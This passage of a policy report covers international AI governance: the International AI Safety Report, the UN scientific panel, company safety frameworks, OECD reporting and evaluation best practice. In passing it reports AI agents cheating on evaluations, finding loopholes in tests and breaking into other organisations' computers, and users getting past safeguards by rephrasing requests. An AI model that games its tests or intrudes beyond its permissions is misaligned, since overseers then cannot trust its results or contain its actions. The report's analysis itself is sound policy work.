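Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards had improved, but that governments could not rely on any one method alone. Users could still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Tests before release did not reliably predict how a model would behave afterwards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary. Bengio and colleagues therefore favour combining several layers of protection and preparing for the incidents that get through,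 for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. This is close to a policy recommendation, though they present it as a conclusion from the evidence that each measure has limits on its own.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding when to act. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that is useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to possible harm in the meantime.

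A 2023 rule that judged models only by the size of their training runs would have been one of these mistakes, because it would have missed much of the progress since. Australia may have made the other. It still had no reporting duty at the time of the Medicare portal breach, and such a duty could have shortened OpenAI's delay.

The dilemma is much less severe for some policies than for others. A duty to report incidents is a small burden compared with a ban, parliament can repeal it, and it produces the evidence that governments lack. Licensing or halting a model is harder to justify on thin evidence because the consequences of being wrong are worse. Developers faced a similar choice in 2025 over biological weapons. They couldn't show that their models were either dangerous or safe, so they accepted the moderate burden of adding safeguards and released the models without waiting for proof.

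### The UN's scientific panel

Governments promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, in a way that informs policy without prescribing it.

The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN selected them in February 2026, and they first met in person in Madrid in April. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than a week before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

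The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers benefits as well as risks. More than 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system, and health workers in poorer regions use tools adapted to local languages. The harms described in the report include sexual deepfakes and chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs. This chatbot behavior has been linked to several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.

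The panel also examined who controls the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Language is another source of inequality. Developers train models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and translation errors can affect diagnoses and treatment, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* in Hong Kong's The Standard.

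The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they hadn't. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa's summary of the findings for reporters: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed."

The panel also adopted the idea of an evidence dilemma, but its executive summary describes the danger that evidence will come too late and omits the danger of acting too early. This omission makes the case for regulation look simpler than it is. Elsewhere, the summary does give a good reason to worry about useless rules. The members observe that dozens of governance instruments already exist and that these rarely include a way to measure whether they work in practice.

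### Do governments need two panels?

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Countries at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Final word on the text | The chair, under the 2024 procedures | The panel's members, by broad consensus |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Benefits, risks and social effects of AI |
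| Main report | About 150 pages before the references | About 45 pages before the references |
| Shorter publications | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |
| Governments involved | 29 countries nominate reviewers | All 193 member states receive the report |

Governments don't control the wording of either report, but both groups have ties that could raise doubts about their independence. One government commissioned the Safety Report, supplies much of its staff and owns the copyright. The United Nations describes its panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution, but one of them, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Independence must therefore mean that members don't take instructions from their employers, which outsiders can't easily check.

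The UN panel took about five months from the selection of its members to publication, while the second Safety Report took about a year from the start of planning. This comparison overstates the panel's speed, because its report is preliminary and much shorter.

The UN panel has a stronger claim than the Safety Report to speak to the whole world. Every country has a vote in the General Assembly, and the panel includes scientists from Russia, Iran, Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis, countries that nominated no one to the Safety Report's advisory panel. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the UN panel's members for reaching a high degree of consensus so quickly.

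Neither panel represents the US government, though. The US has no nominee on the Safety Report's panel, and the two Americans on the UN's panel serve as individuals. *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, argues that meaningful cooperation on AI depends on agreement between the US and China. If so, the UN panel's wide membership will make its report easier for most governments to accept but will do little to change what the leading developers are allowed to build.

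The two groups have tried to divide the work. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition, partly to complement the UN panel, which covers broader social questions. But both reports still cover agents, cyberattacks, jobs and loss of control, which was the subject of the UN panel's first thematic brief.

The UN panel and the Safety Report also share people. Besides Bengio, the panel includes Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both senior advisers to the Safety Report. Ministers should therefore not treat agreement between the two groups' reports as independent confirmation.

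Some duplication between the UN panel's work and the Safety Report is probably justified, because a Kenyan or Pakistani official may trust a UN document more than one produced in a British institute. But it takes up the time of a small pool of experts and of ministries with few people to read either report. The UN panel could reduce this burden by relying on the Safety Report for technical detail and spending more of its own time on what frontier AI means for countries that don't build it.

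### Are the reports too late and too cautious?

A report's conclusions can become outdated within months. The February edition said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that by September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio said the three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had all been present in a real system.

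Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible. The February report defined loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain it, which requires more than a break-in. The report had also warned that models were finding loopholes in evaluations, and the UN panel concluded that OpenAI's agents had been trying to cheat on one. So the report had identified the right problem, but a minister who read only its line about current capabilities could have thought there was more time.

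The authors concede the criticism about delay and have responded by publishing more often. Shorter publications help, but they still take time. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident came out on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models came out on the same day, so the leaders who signed it can't have relied on the published brief when they agreed the text. Experts who synthesise evidence have to wait for others to produce it, and a government that needs a warning within days has to get it from a developer, a security agency or another government.

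Another objection is that seeking consensus hides disagreement. Ressa said the UN panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That keeps out weak claims, but it can also keep out a well-founded warning or doubt that only a minority shares. Members affirm broad agreement with the report but don't have to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell whether 39 members support a particular sentence or 25.

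The Safety Report's procedures require it to explain disagreement. It does so by reporting that economists are divided over jobs and by presenting four OECD scenarios for future progress, which range from stagnation to acceleration. Footnotes for dissenting nominees also help show disagreement, though few ministers will read them.

Bengio made a related argument for the UN panel. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts disagree. Reporters had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

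Bengio's distinction is sound, but governments also have to make decisions about extrapolations. The panel could help by publishing how many of its 40 members support each major finding and what the others think. This would take little extra work, and a minister would learn more from it than from the phrase "broad consensus".

### Have governments used the reports?

Governments have received the reports, and some have helped to publicise them. Countries' nominees to the Safety Report's panel are supposed to share and promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the second edition and names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw,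 wrote in a foreword to the second edition that it should help countries shape their national strategies.

Ministers also discussed the report at the New Delhi summit, in a session that included Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of the UK's institute, Adam Beaumont (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). The report has reached people outside government too. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, in Kenya's The Standard, covered its presentation at Daystar University in September, seven months after the report's publication.

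These examples show that officials know about the Safety Report. None is a national strategy, parliamentary paper or regulatory guidance that cites it, and none shows a government changing a decision because of it. A citation in such a document would be stronger evidence of use, although officials can cite a report to support a policy they had already chosen.

The reports' influence is harder to trace because they stay neutral and make no specific recommendations that could be compared with later laws. If a minister funds more model testing after reading about the limits of current tests, the budget may never mention the reports. The clearest borrowing so far is the UN panel's use of the term "evidence dilemma", but this is weak evidence that governments have taken up the idea, because Bengio chairs both the panel and the group that writes the reports.

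## What is good practice in managing frontier AI risk?

The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies, but governments and companies have used other forums to promote a routine for managing frontier AI risk. A developer works out how a model could cause serious harm, sets thresholds, tests the model against them, adds safeguards and decides whether to proceed. It then reports what it did, and someone else checks. The steps are fairly uncontroversial, but people disagree about how firmly companies should commit to them and how much harm they prevent.

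### Following one risk through the cycle

Cyberattacks are a useful example because almost every safety framework covers them. Eleven of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 named cyberattacks or malware as a risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research group that tests AI models.

The developer starts with threat modelling, which means describing how a harm could come about in enough detail to plan for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Meta. In it, a model breaks into a large company's network without human help, even though the company has installed every security update and requires more than a password to log in. The model finds sensitive data, moves between machines, and steals trade secrets or demands a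 ransom. It does this quickly, or for much less than such an attack costs on the black market. Testers can then check for a capability that Meta says the model would need, which is solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional.

Next, the developer sets a threshold. OpenAI set two for cybersecurity. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI required security controls and safeguards for it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI committed to halting development in that case until its safeguards met a stricter standard.

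Developers should base thresholds on a risk tolerance, which is the amount of harm they will accept at a given likelihood. An attack that costs $1 billion once a century is a much smaller risk than one that does so every year. xAI set a limit for misuse of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company stated what probability of such a disaster it would accept.

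The developer then tests the model, and has to keep testing it after release because better tools can make it more capable. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, but seven of the twelve companies gave little or no indication of how often they would test. A model can also pass its tests and still be unsafe, because red teams, the specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often miss flaws when they lack access or resources.

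A model that crosses the threshold needs protection against theft and misuse. Security measures should stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. To prevent misuse, OpenAI aimed for a model that resists prompts meant to bypass its restrictions, monitoring that catches harmful use, and limits on access for users the company hasn't vetted. Vetting is particularly useful in cybersecurity, because a bank testing its own defences and a criminal planning to attack it may ask a model the same questions.

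Somebody then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision before release.

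Developers usually report by publishing a system card, a document that sets out the test results and the model's known limits. Publishing everything about a model's hacking capabilities could help attackers, so a government may need a confidential version. Developers sometimes release a model without even a public card, as xAI did with Grok 4 despite having promised to share evaluation results.

The last step is an outside check. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that it had run its hacking tests on schedule without judging whether they were hard enough.

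### How company policies became international promises

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first in September of that year, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 drew on those three developers' frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The summit spread a practice that developers had already worked out for themselves, which may help explain why so many were willing to sign.

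Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay within them. If the company couldn't keep a model's risks within those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reported that, as of September 2024, three companies had published frameworks and another 13 had signalled that they would do so by the deadline. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, four more companies had joined the commitments, and twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six of the other eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Some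 companies were late. xAI, for example, had a draft in February 2025 but did not release the final version until August.

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, nine of them after the summit. That is a reasonable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. Some of the nine might have published anyway, but a public promise with a deadline probably helped.

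Every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't contain, but METR found that only eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development.

The list of Seoul signatories also leaves out a lot of activity in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, but both were among 17 Chinese companies that made separate commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The companies pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework for Chinese developers. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on development or release, and it includes detailed thresholds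 for cyberattacks.

The Chinese framework closely resembles the ones from Seoul, but the resemblance doesn't show where its writers got the idea, since they could have read Anthropic's policy online without anyone attending a summit. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, as the European Union and some American states have begun to do.

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect from voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the American government, most of them in 2023. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

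The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores measure how much the public could confirm by the end of 2024, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company's security was poor. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and some may have had good reasons to keep their defences secret.

### How good are the frameworks?

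Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI tried to measure in detail what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. They took practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, adapted them to AI and turned them into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, giving definite promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers scored each company first, two others reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

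Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks |
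| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | No company stated how severe and how probable a harm it would accept |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | The median was 6% for measures against loss of control |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% | Seven companies scored zero on internal audit |

The differences between the rows matter more than the ranking. Governance has the largest gap between typical and best commitments, even though banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for decades. On most of these points, at least one AI company has made a good commitment that the others could copy. G42 had a management committee for risk, OpenAI's board had a safety committee, and NVIDIA promised regular emergency drills. A forum could help by getting companies to compare what they do.

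Risk analysis is harder, and even the best commitments reach only 39%. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to get round them. Companies can't copy a method that nobody has developed, so governments would do better to fund research on risk analysis than to urge companies to copy each other.

The researchers chose a demanding standard, so the top score of 34% is less alarming than it sounds, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only written commitments, so a company can get a high score for promises it ignores, or a low one because it writes little about its excellent safety work. The method also does not distinguish a well-chosen threshold from one that is far too high.

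The ranking depends partly on what is counted. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a rival rating that also covers companies' other safety work, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42's third place warrants some caution because, as the researchers disclose, SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Smaller companies may also find it easier to promise a lot, since their models are less likely to reach the thresholds that would make the promises burdensome.

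The study is therefore useful to regulators, who need to know what an outsider can hold a company to, but it is a poor guide to which company's next model will be safest.

### What happens when prevention fails?

Most frameworks explain what one company will do to keep its own models from causing harm. A serious cyberattack would also involve cloud providers, hospitals, power companies and governments. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the frameworks do little to prepare these groups to respond together, so they would have to improvise in a crisis. One of his examples is a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety controls. A company that plans for cyber and biological risks separately might not be prepared for such an attack.

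Mengesha blames incentives, because a company that pays for emergency capacity or slows down a release bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. Uncertainty about what others will do adds to the problem. He cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger point was, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

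Other fields have partly solved this problem. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the nuclear industry has a shared scale for classifying accidents. Mengesha proposes a similar tool for AI, a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act on its plan could lose a deposit.

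The Medicare portal breach shows why such a registry could help. If OpenAI and Services Australia had both filed plans in advance, they would have had to write down whom to call. But the registry would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner, and that was the longest delay.

The full registry may be more than governments need at first. Companies would resist revealing how they weigh safety against speed, and plans go out of date unless somebody pays to maintain them. A contact list and an annual joint exercise would be much cheaper and would have addressed the worst of the Australian confusion. NVIDIA already promises to run internal drills, so inviting a government agency to one would be a small step.

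### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 began its own effort in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. It covers much of the same cycle as the safety frameworks, and adds subjects such as labelling AI-generated content and using AI to address social problems. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations that adopted the code were following it. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI advised on the design of the monitoring, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

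The result was a voluntary reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. It asked organisations to describe their practices in seven areas, in their own words (UDLAP, a Mexican university, has a summary). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications puts the first batch, published that April, at 19 companies (*Reporting Framework*). The OECD working paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 reports, and the OECD now puts the first-round total at 25 (*Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The reporting organisations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions (OECD, 2025).

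The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that developers of highly capable models used capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that many organisations used red teams. Large technology firms had more advanced methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Few organisations had put watermarks or similar labels on AI-generated content. Several participants said that preparing their reports had been unexpectedly useful internally, because it clarified roles and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives.

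That may be a benefit, but it doesn't help an outsider compare companies. Some companies were unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. On cyberattacks, one company might describe how it tests a single model's hacking skills, while another describes how it protects its own computers. Both would have answered in good faith, but a reader couldn't tell which company manages the risk better. The reports also vary in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) lists a 10-page report from the Japanese company ABEJA, 18 pages from Hitachi and 23 from Amazon.

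The OECD publishes what organisations submit without reviewing or verifying it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, notes that the Brookings review by Bogen and colleagues found the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. Bogen and colleagues still considered the framework potentially an important advance, because companies could learn from each other's reports and business customers could use them to choose between suppliers.

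Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalize honest companies and discourage participation. The worry is reasonable when nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But the OECD could make the reports comparable without ranking them. It could ask how many days a company allows itself to report a breach, or how often it tests a model after release, and publish the answers side by side.

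In May 2026 the OECD introduced a second version. It has more structured questions, separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them, and questions about AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to report, according to the OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD's next review will cover reports received by 1 September 2026.

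More structure should make the answers easier to compare, but the new version still has no question about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. This gap is serious because a developer could file a complete report on its risk management without mentioning that its model can break into computers. *Unmitigated?* proposes that reporting frameworks require companies to link each risk to its safeguards, and notes that detailed catalogues of safeguards already exist. Requiring these links would probably improve the reports more than adding another 50 participants.

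### Does "best practice" mean that it works?

Most of the frontier AI practices that summits and the OECD promote as best practice have not been shown to work, though officials may assume they have. The real-world effectiveness of safety frameworks remains largely untested, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Bengio and colleagues likewise found little evidence on how much these measures reduce risk in real conditions, or on how well companies keep their voluntary commitments.

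The break-ins of 2026 give some reason for doubt, because relatively good frameworks didn't prevent them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which came first, second and fourth in SaferAI's ranking, all reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. This doesn't show that the frameworks made things worse or did nothing. These companies run some of the most capable agents, so they have more chances to fail. They also looked for breaches and disclosed them, whereas a company with a worse framework might never have noticed its own.

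Better evidence will be hard to get for the most severe harms, because disasters are rare and nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguard. It should be easier to get for individual steps. Developers could measure how often testers get round a safeguard, or how long monitoring takes to catch an agent that has left its test environment. A forum that collected these figures could recommend practices based on their results.

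Another weakness of the label is that agreement can shift towards weaker rules. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. It also dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, with a single vaguer one. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. A company may have a good reason to revise a threshold, but unless it gives one, outsiders can't tell whether the change reflects what it has learned or a weaker commitment to safety.

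In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was a bigger change because Anthropic had started the practice and had the highest-scoring framework. Unlike the other two companies, it published extensive reasons. Mengesha, writing the same year, still described the leading companies' pledges to halt as firm, which shows how quickly an account of best practice can go out of date.

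A serious argument for making such promises conditional is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful developers may produce the same dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework and the earlier version of Anthropic's already took competitors' behaviour into account.

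But every company can make the same argument. If each one measures its safeguards against its competitors', one company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to follow. Each might truthfully claim to be in line with industry practice the whole time. A forum that defines best practice as whatever the leading companies do would only record the decline. Companies would lose this excuse only if they were all bound by the same rule, or had an agreement that they trusted each other to keep.

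Defenders of voluntary practice reply that it is how people find workable rules. Wang and colleagues criticize its results but acknowledge that it lets companies try different approaches, aim for more than avoiding legal trouble, and use one approach in countries with different laws. Microsoft defended its use of descriptive thresholds on similar grounds, saying that understanding of frontier risk was still developing and that it wanted flexibility.

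The history mostly supports the defenders. A law written in 2023 would probably have been worse, because no government then knew enough to set a sensible threshold for a model's hacking skills. Three companies tried out their own thresholds, others copied and varied them, and legislators later had these to start from.

But experiments are only useful if somebody records the results, and the voluntary system has been bad at this. The Seoul companies had to publish their plans, but nobody had to collect the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it and whether they changed anything as a result. Such reports would make the case for voluntary practice much stronger. That case weakens with time. In 2024 a company could fairly say it was still finding out what worked, but by late 2026 several companies'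 frameworks were more than two years old, and governments could reasonably ask what those companies had learned.

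## What is good practice in testing a frontier model?

Every safety framework depends on tests, because a threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. Developers run most of these tests, but AI safety institutes and other third-party evaluators run their own. The institutes compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

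In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice document, a 20-page guide to one common kind of test. Most of the advice is sound, and a reader can check some of it with arithmetic. But the guide doesn't cover the tests that matter most for frontier risk.

### The Network's change of name

According to the Australian government, the Network builds on a statement of intent about AI safety science that governments released at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The American institute founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the current name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and the UK became coordinator.

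The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the renaming of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement is largely about public trust, which ministers hope will increase AI adoption, and the word "safety" appears only in the old name. The trade press highlighted the omission in its headlines, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

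American officials had already started dropping the word "safety". In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, set up alongside the institute, removed the word from its name in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Its six new task groups still include one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security. That suggests the work on dangers continues, but the consortium has published too little about its activities for outsiders to be sure.

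Renaming the Network changed its stated purpose more than its work. The ten members stayed, and they had been comparing testing methods since the start. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the new name as a sign of long-term emphasis on rigorous evaluation of both capabilities and risks. The American government takes part through CAISI, which is housed in a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's aims in taking part are to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

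The new name may have been necessary to keep the United States involved. Washington has rejected global control of AI, yet CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and helped shape the Network's advice. The change seems worthwhile, since under either name an institute can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

### Deciding what to measure

In February 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) turns several of these points into detailed instructions for third-party evaluators. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another large language model (LLM), marks the model's answers without a person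 judging each one. The Network chose these tests because new evaluators will probably start with them.

An evaluator should first write down why it is running the test. An institute that wants to know whether a new model would help an unskilled criminal lock a hospital out of its records would need a different test from a hospital choosing a model for its own security staff, although both tests would involve hacking.

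The institute then defines what it will measure, which specialists call the measurement construct. The definition should be specific enough to test, such as "the ability to find the flaw in a short piece of code and explain how to exploit it" rather than "hacking ability". It should also state what it excludes. The evaluator should measure each skill separately, because a model might find flaws well but write unconvincing scam emails, and a combined score would hide the difference.

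Next, the institute chooses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Many benchmarks are public, and the testing packages Inspect (from the UK) and Moonshot (from Singapore) include a large selection. The Network advises evaluators to read the questions where they can and to record what the benchmark actually measures. For example, a multiple-choice quiz called "Cyberattack Skills" might only measure whether a model knows the vocabulary, not whether it can carry out an attack.

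The questions also have to be the right difficulty. When every leading model scores close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and evaluators can't use it to compare them. A score of 10% is hard to interpret until the evaluator knows how people do on the same questions. If professionals score 12%, a model that scores 10% is impressive.

Models may also have seen the test questions before, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web. This problem, called contamination, makes a memorised answer look like a skill. Evaluators can reduce it by keeping the questions or answers private. In 2026, NIST started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The agency warned against drawing strong conclusions from the early results, because the first version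 has few datasets and tasks.

Automated marking tempts evaluators to measure whatever software can mark. In the hospital example, the institute wanted to know whether the model's explanation would have helped a confused beginner. A program can't easily check that, though it can easily check whether the model named the right flaw. The Network therefore asks evaluators to justify using automated marking.

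### Getting the model to show what it can do

After choosing a benchmark, the evaluator writes a protocol that fixes which questions to ask, how to word them and how to mark the answers. The marking should be the same for every model. An evaluator who wants to measure what each model can do should look for wording that suits each one, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another and make its score a poor measure of its abilities. The prompt should stay fixed only if the aim is to test how well that prompt works.

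This search is part of capability elicitation, where the goal isn't always the highest possible score. A hospital wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use, while an institute worried about criminals wants to know what a determined attacker could get it to do.

Several settings can change a test's result. Many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually raises both the score and the cost. The evaluator must also decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. The choice of hosting company matters too, because some hosts run a compressed version of the model that is cheaper and less capable.

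The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. If a model solves a hacking task in 20% of independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The second figure better reflects the chances of a criminal who can keep trying, provided the failures don't set off an alarm.

All this adjusting requires questions to practise on, and evaluators must not practise on the questions that produce the final score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the benchmark into three sets with no questions in common:

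| Set | Suggested size | What the evaluator does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Reads the answers by hand to see how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Compares prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | Runs the final test once, after all tuning has finished |

In an invented example without the split, an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions. The model's true success rate is 60% with every prompt, but luck will push some scores above that and others below. If the luck is independent each time, the best of the 20 scores will average about 73%. An evaluator who reports that score overstates the model's success rate by about 13 points, and the same prompt would score about 60% on new questions.

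In a real test the inflation would usually be smaller, because all 20 prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together. But the score would still be inflated, and trying 200 prompts would inflate it more than trying 20.

The suggested percentages are less well supported than the principle. The Network describes them as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. A tester with 10,000 questions doesn't need to use 7,000 of them for tuning. The problem is harder with only 200 questions, because the rule leaves just 40 to 60 for the final score.

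### Running the test and checking the answers

The Network's advice on code and record-keeping is ordinary good practice in software. Evaluators should number each version of a test, start with a small run to catch bugs, and keep full logs of what the model received and produced, along with the model version and every setting. The average score isn't enough, because a model that refused 15 questions would get the same score as one that answered them wrongly, even though a criminal might find a way round the refusals.

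An automated marker needs checking too. Simple rules work well for checking a number or whether code runs. Longer answers usually need an LLM as a judge, and the evaluator should compare its marks with people's marks on a representative sample. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones, perhaps because they sound confident. A model that is right 60% of the time would then score 70%. Asking more questions wouldn't correct the score, because the judge would make the same mistake on those.

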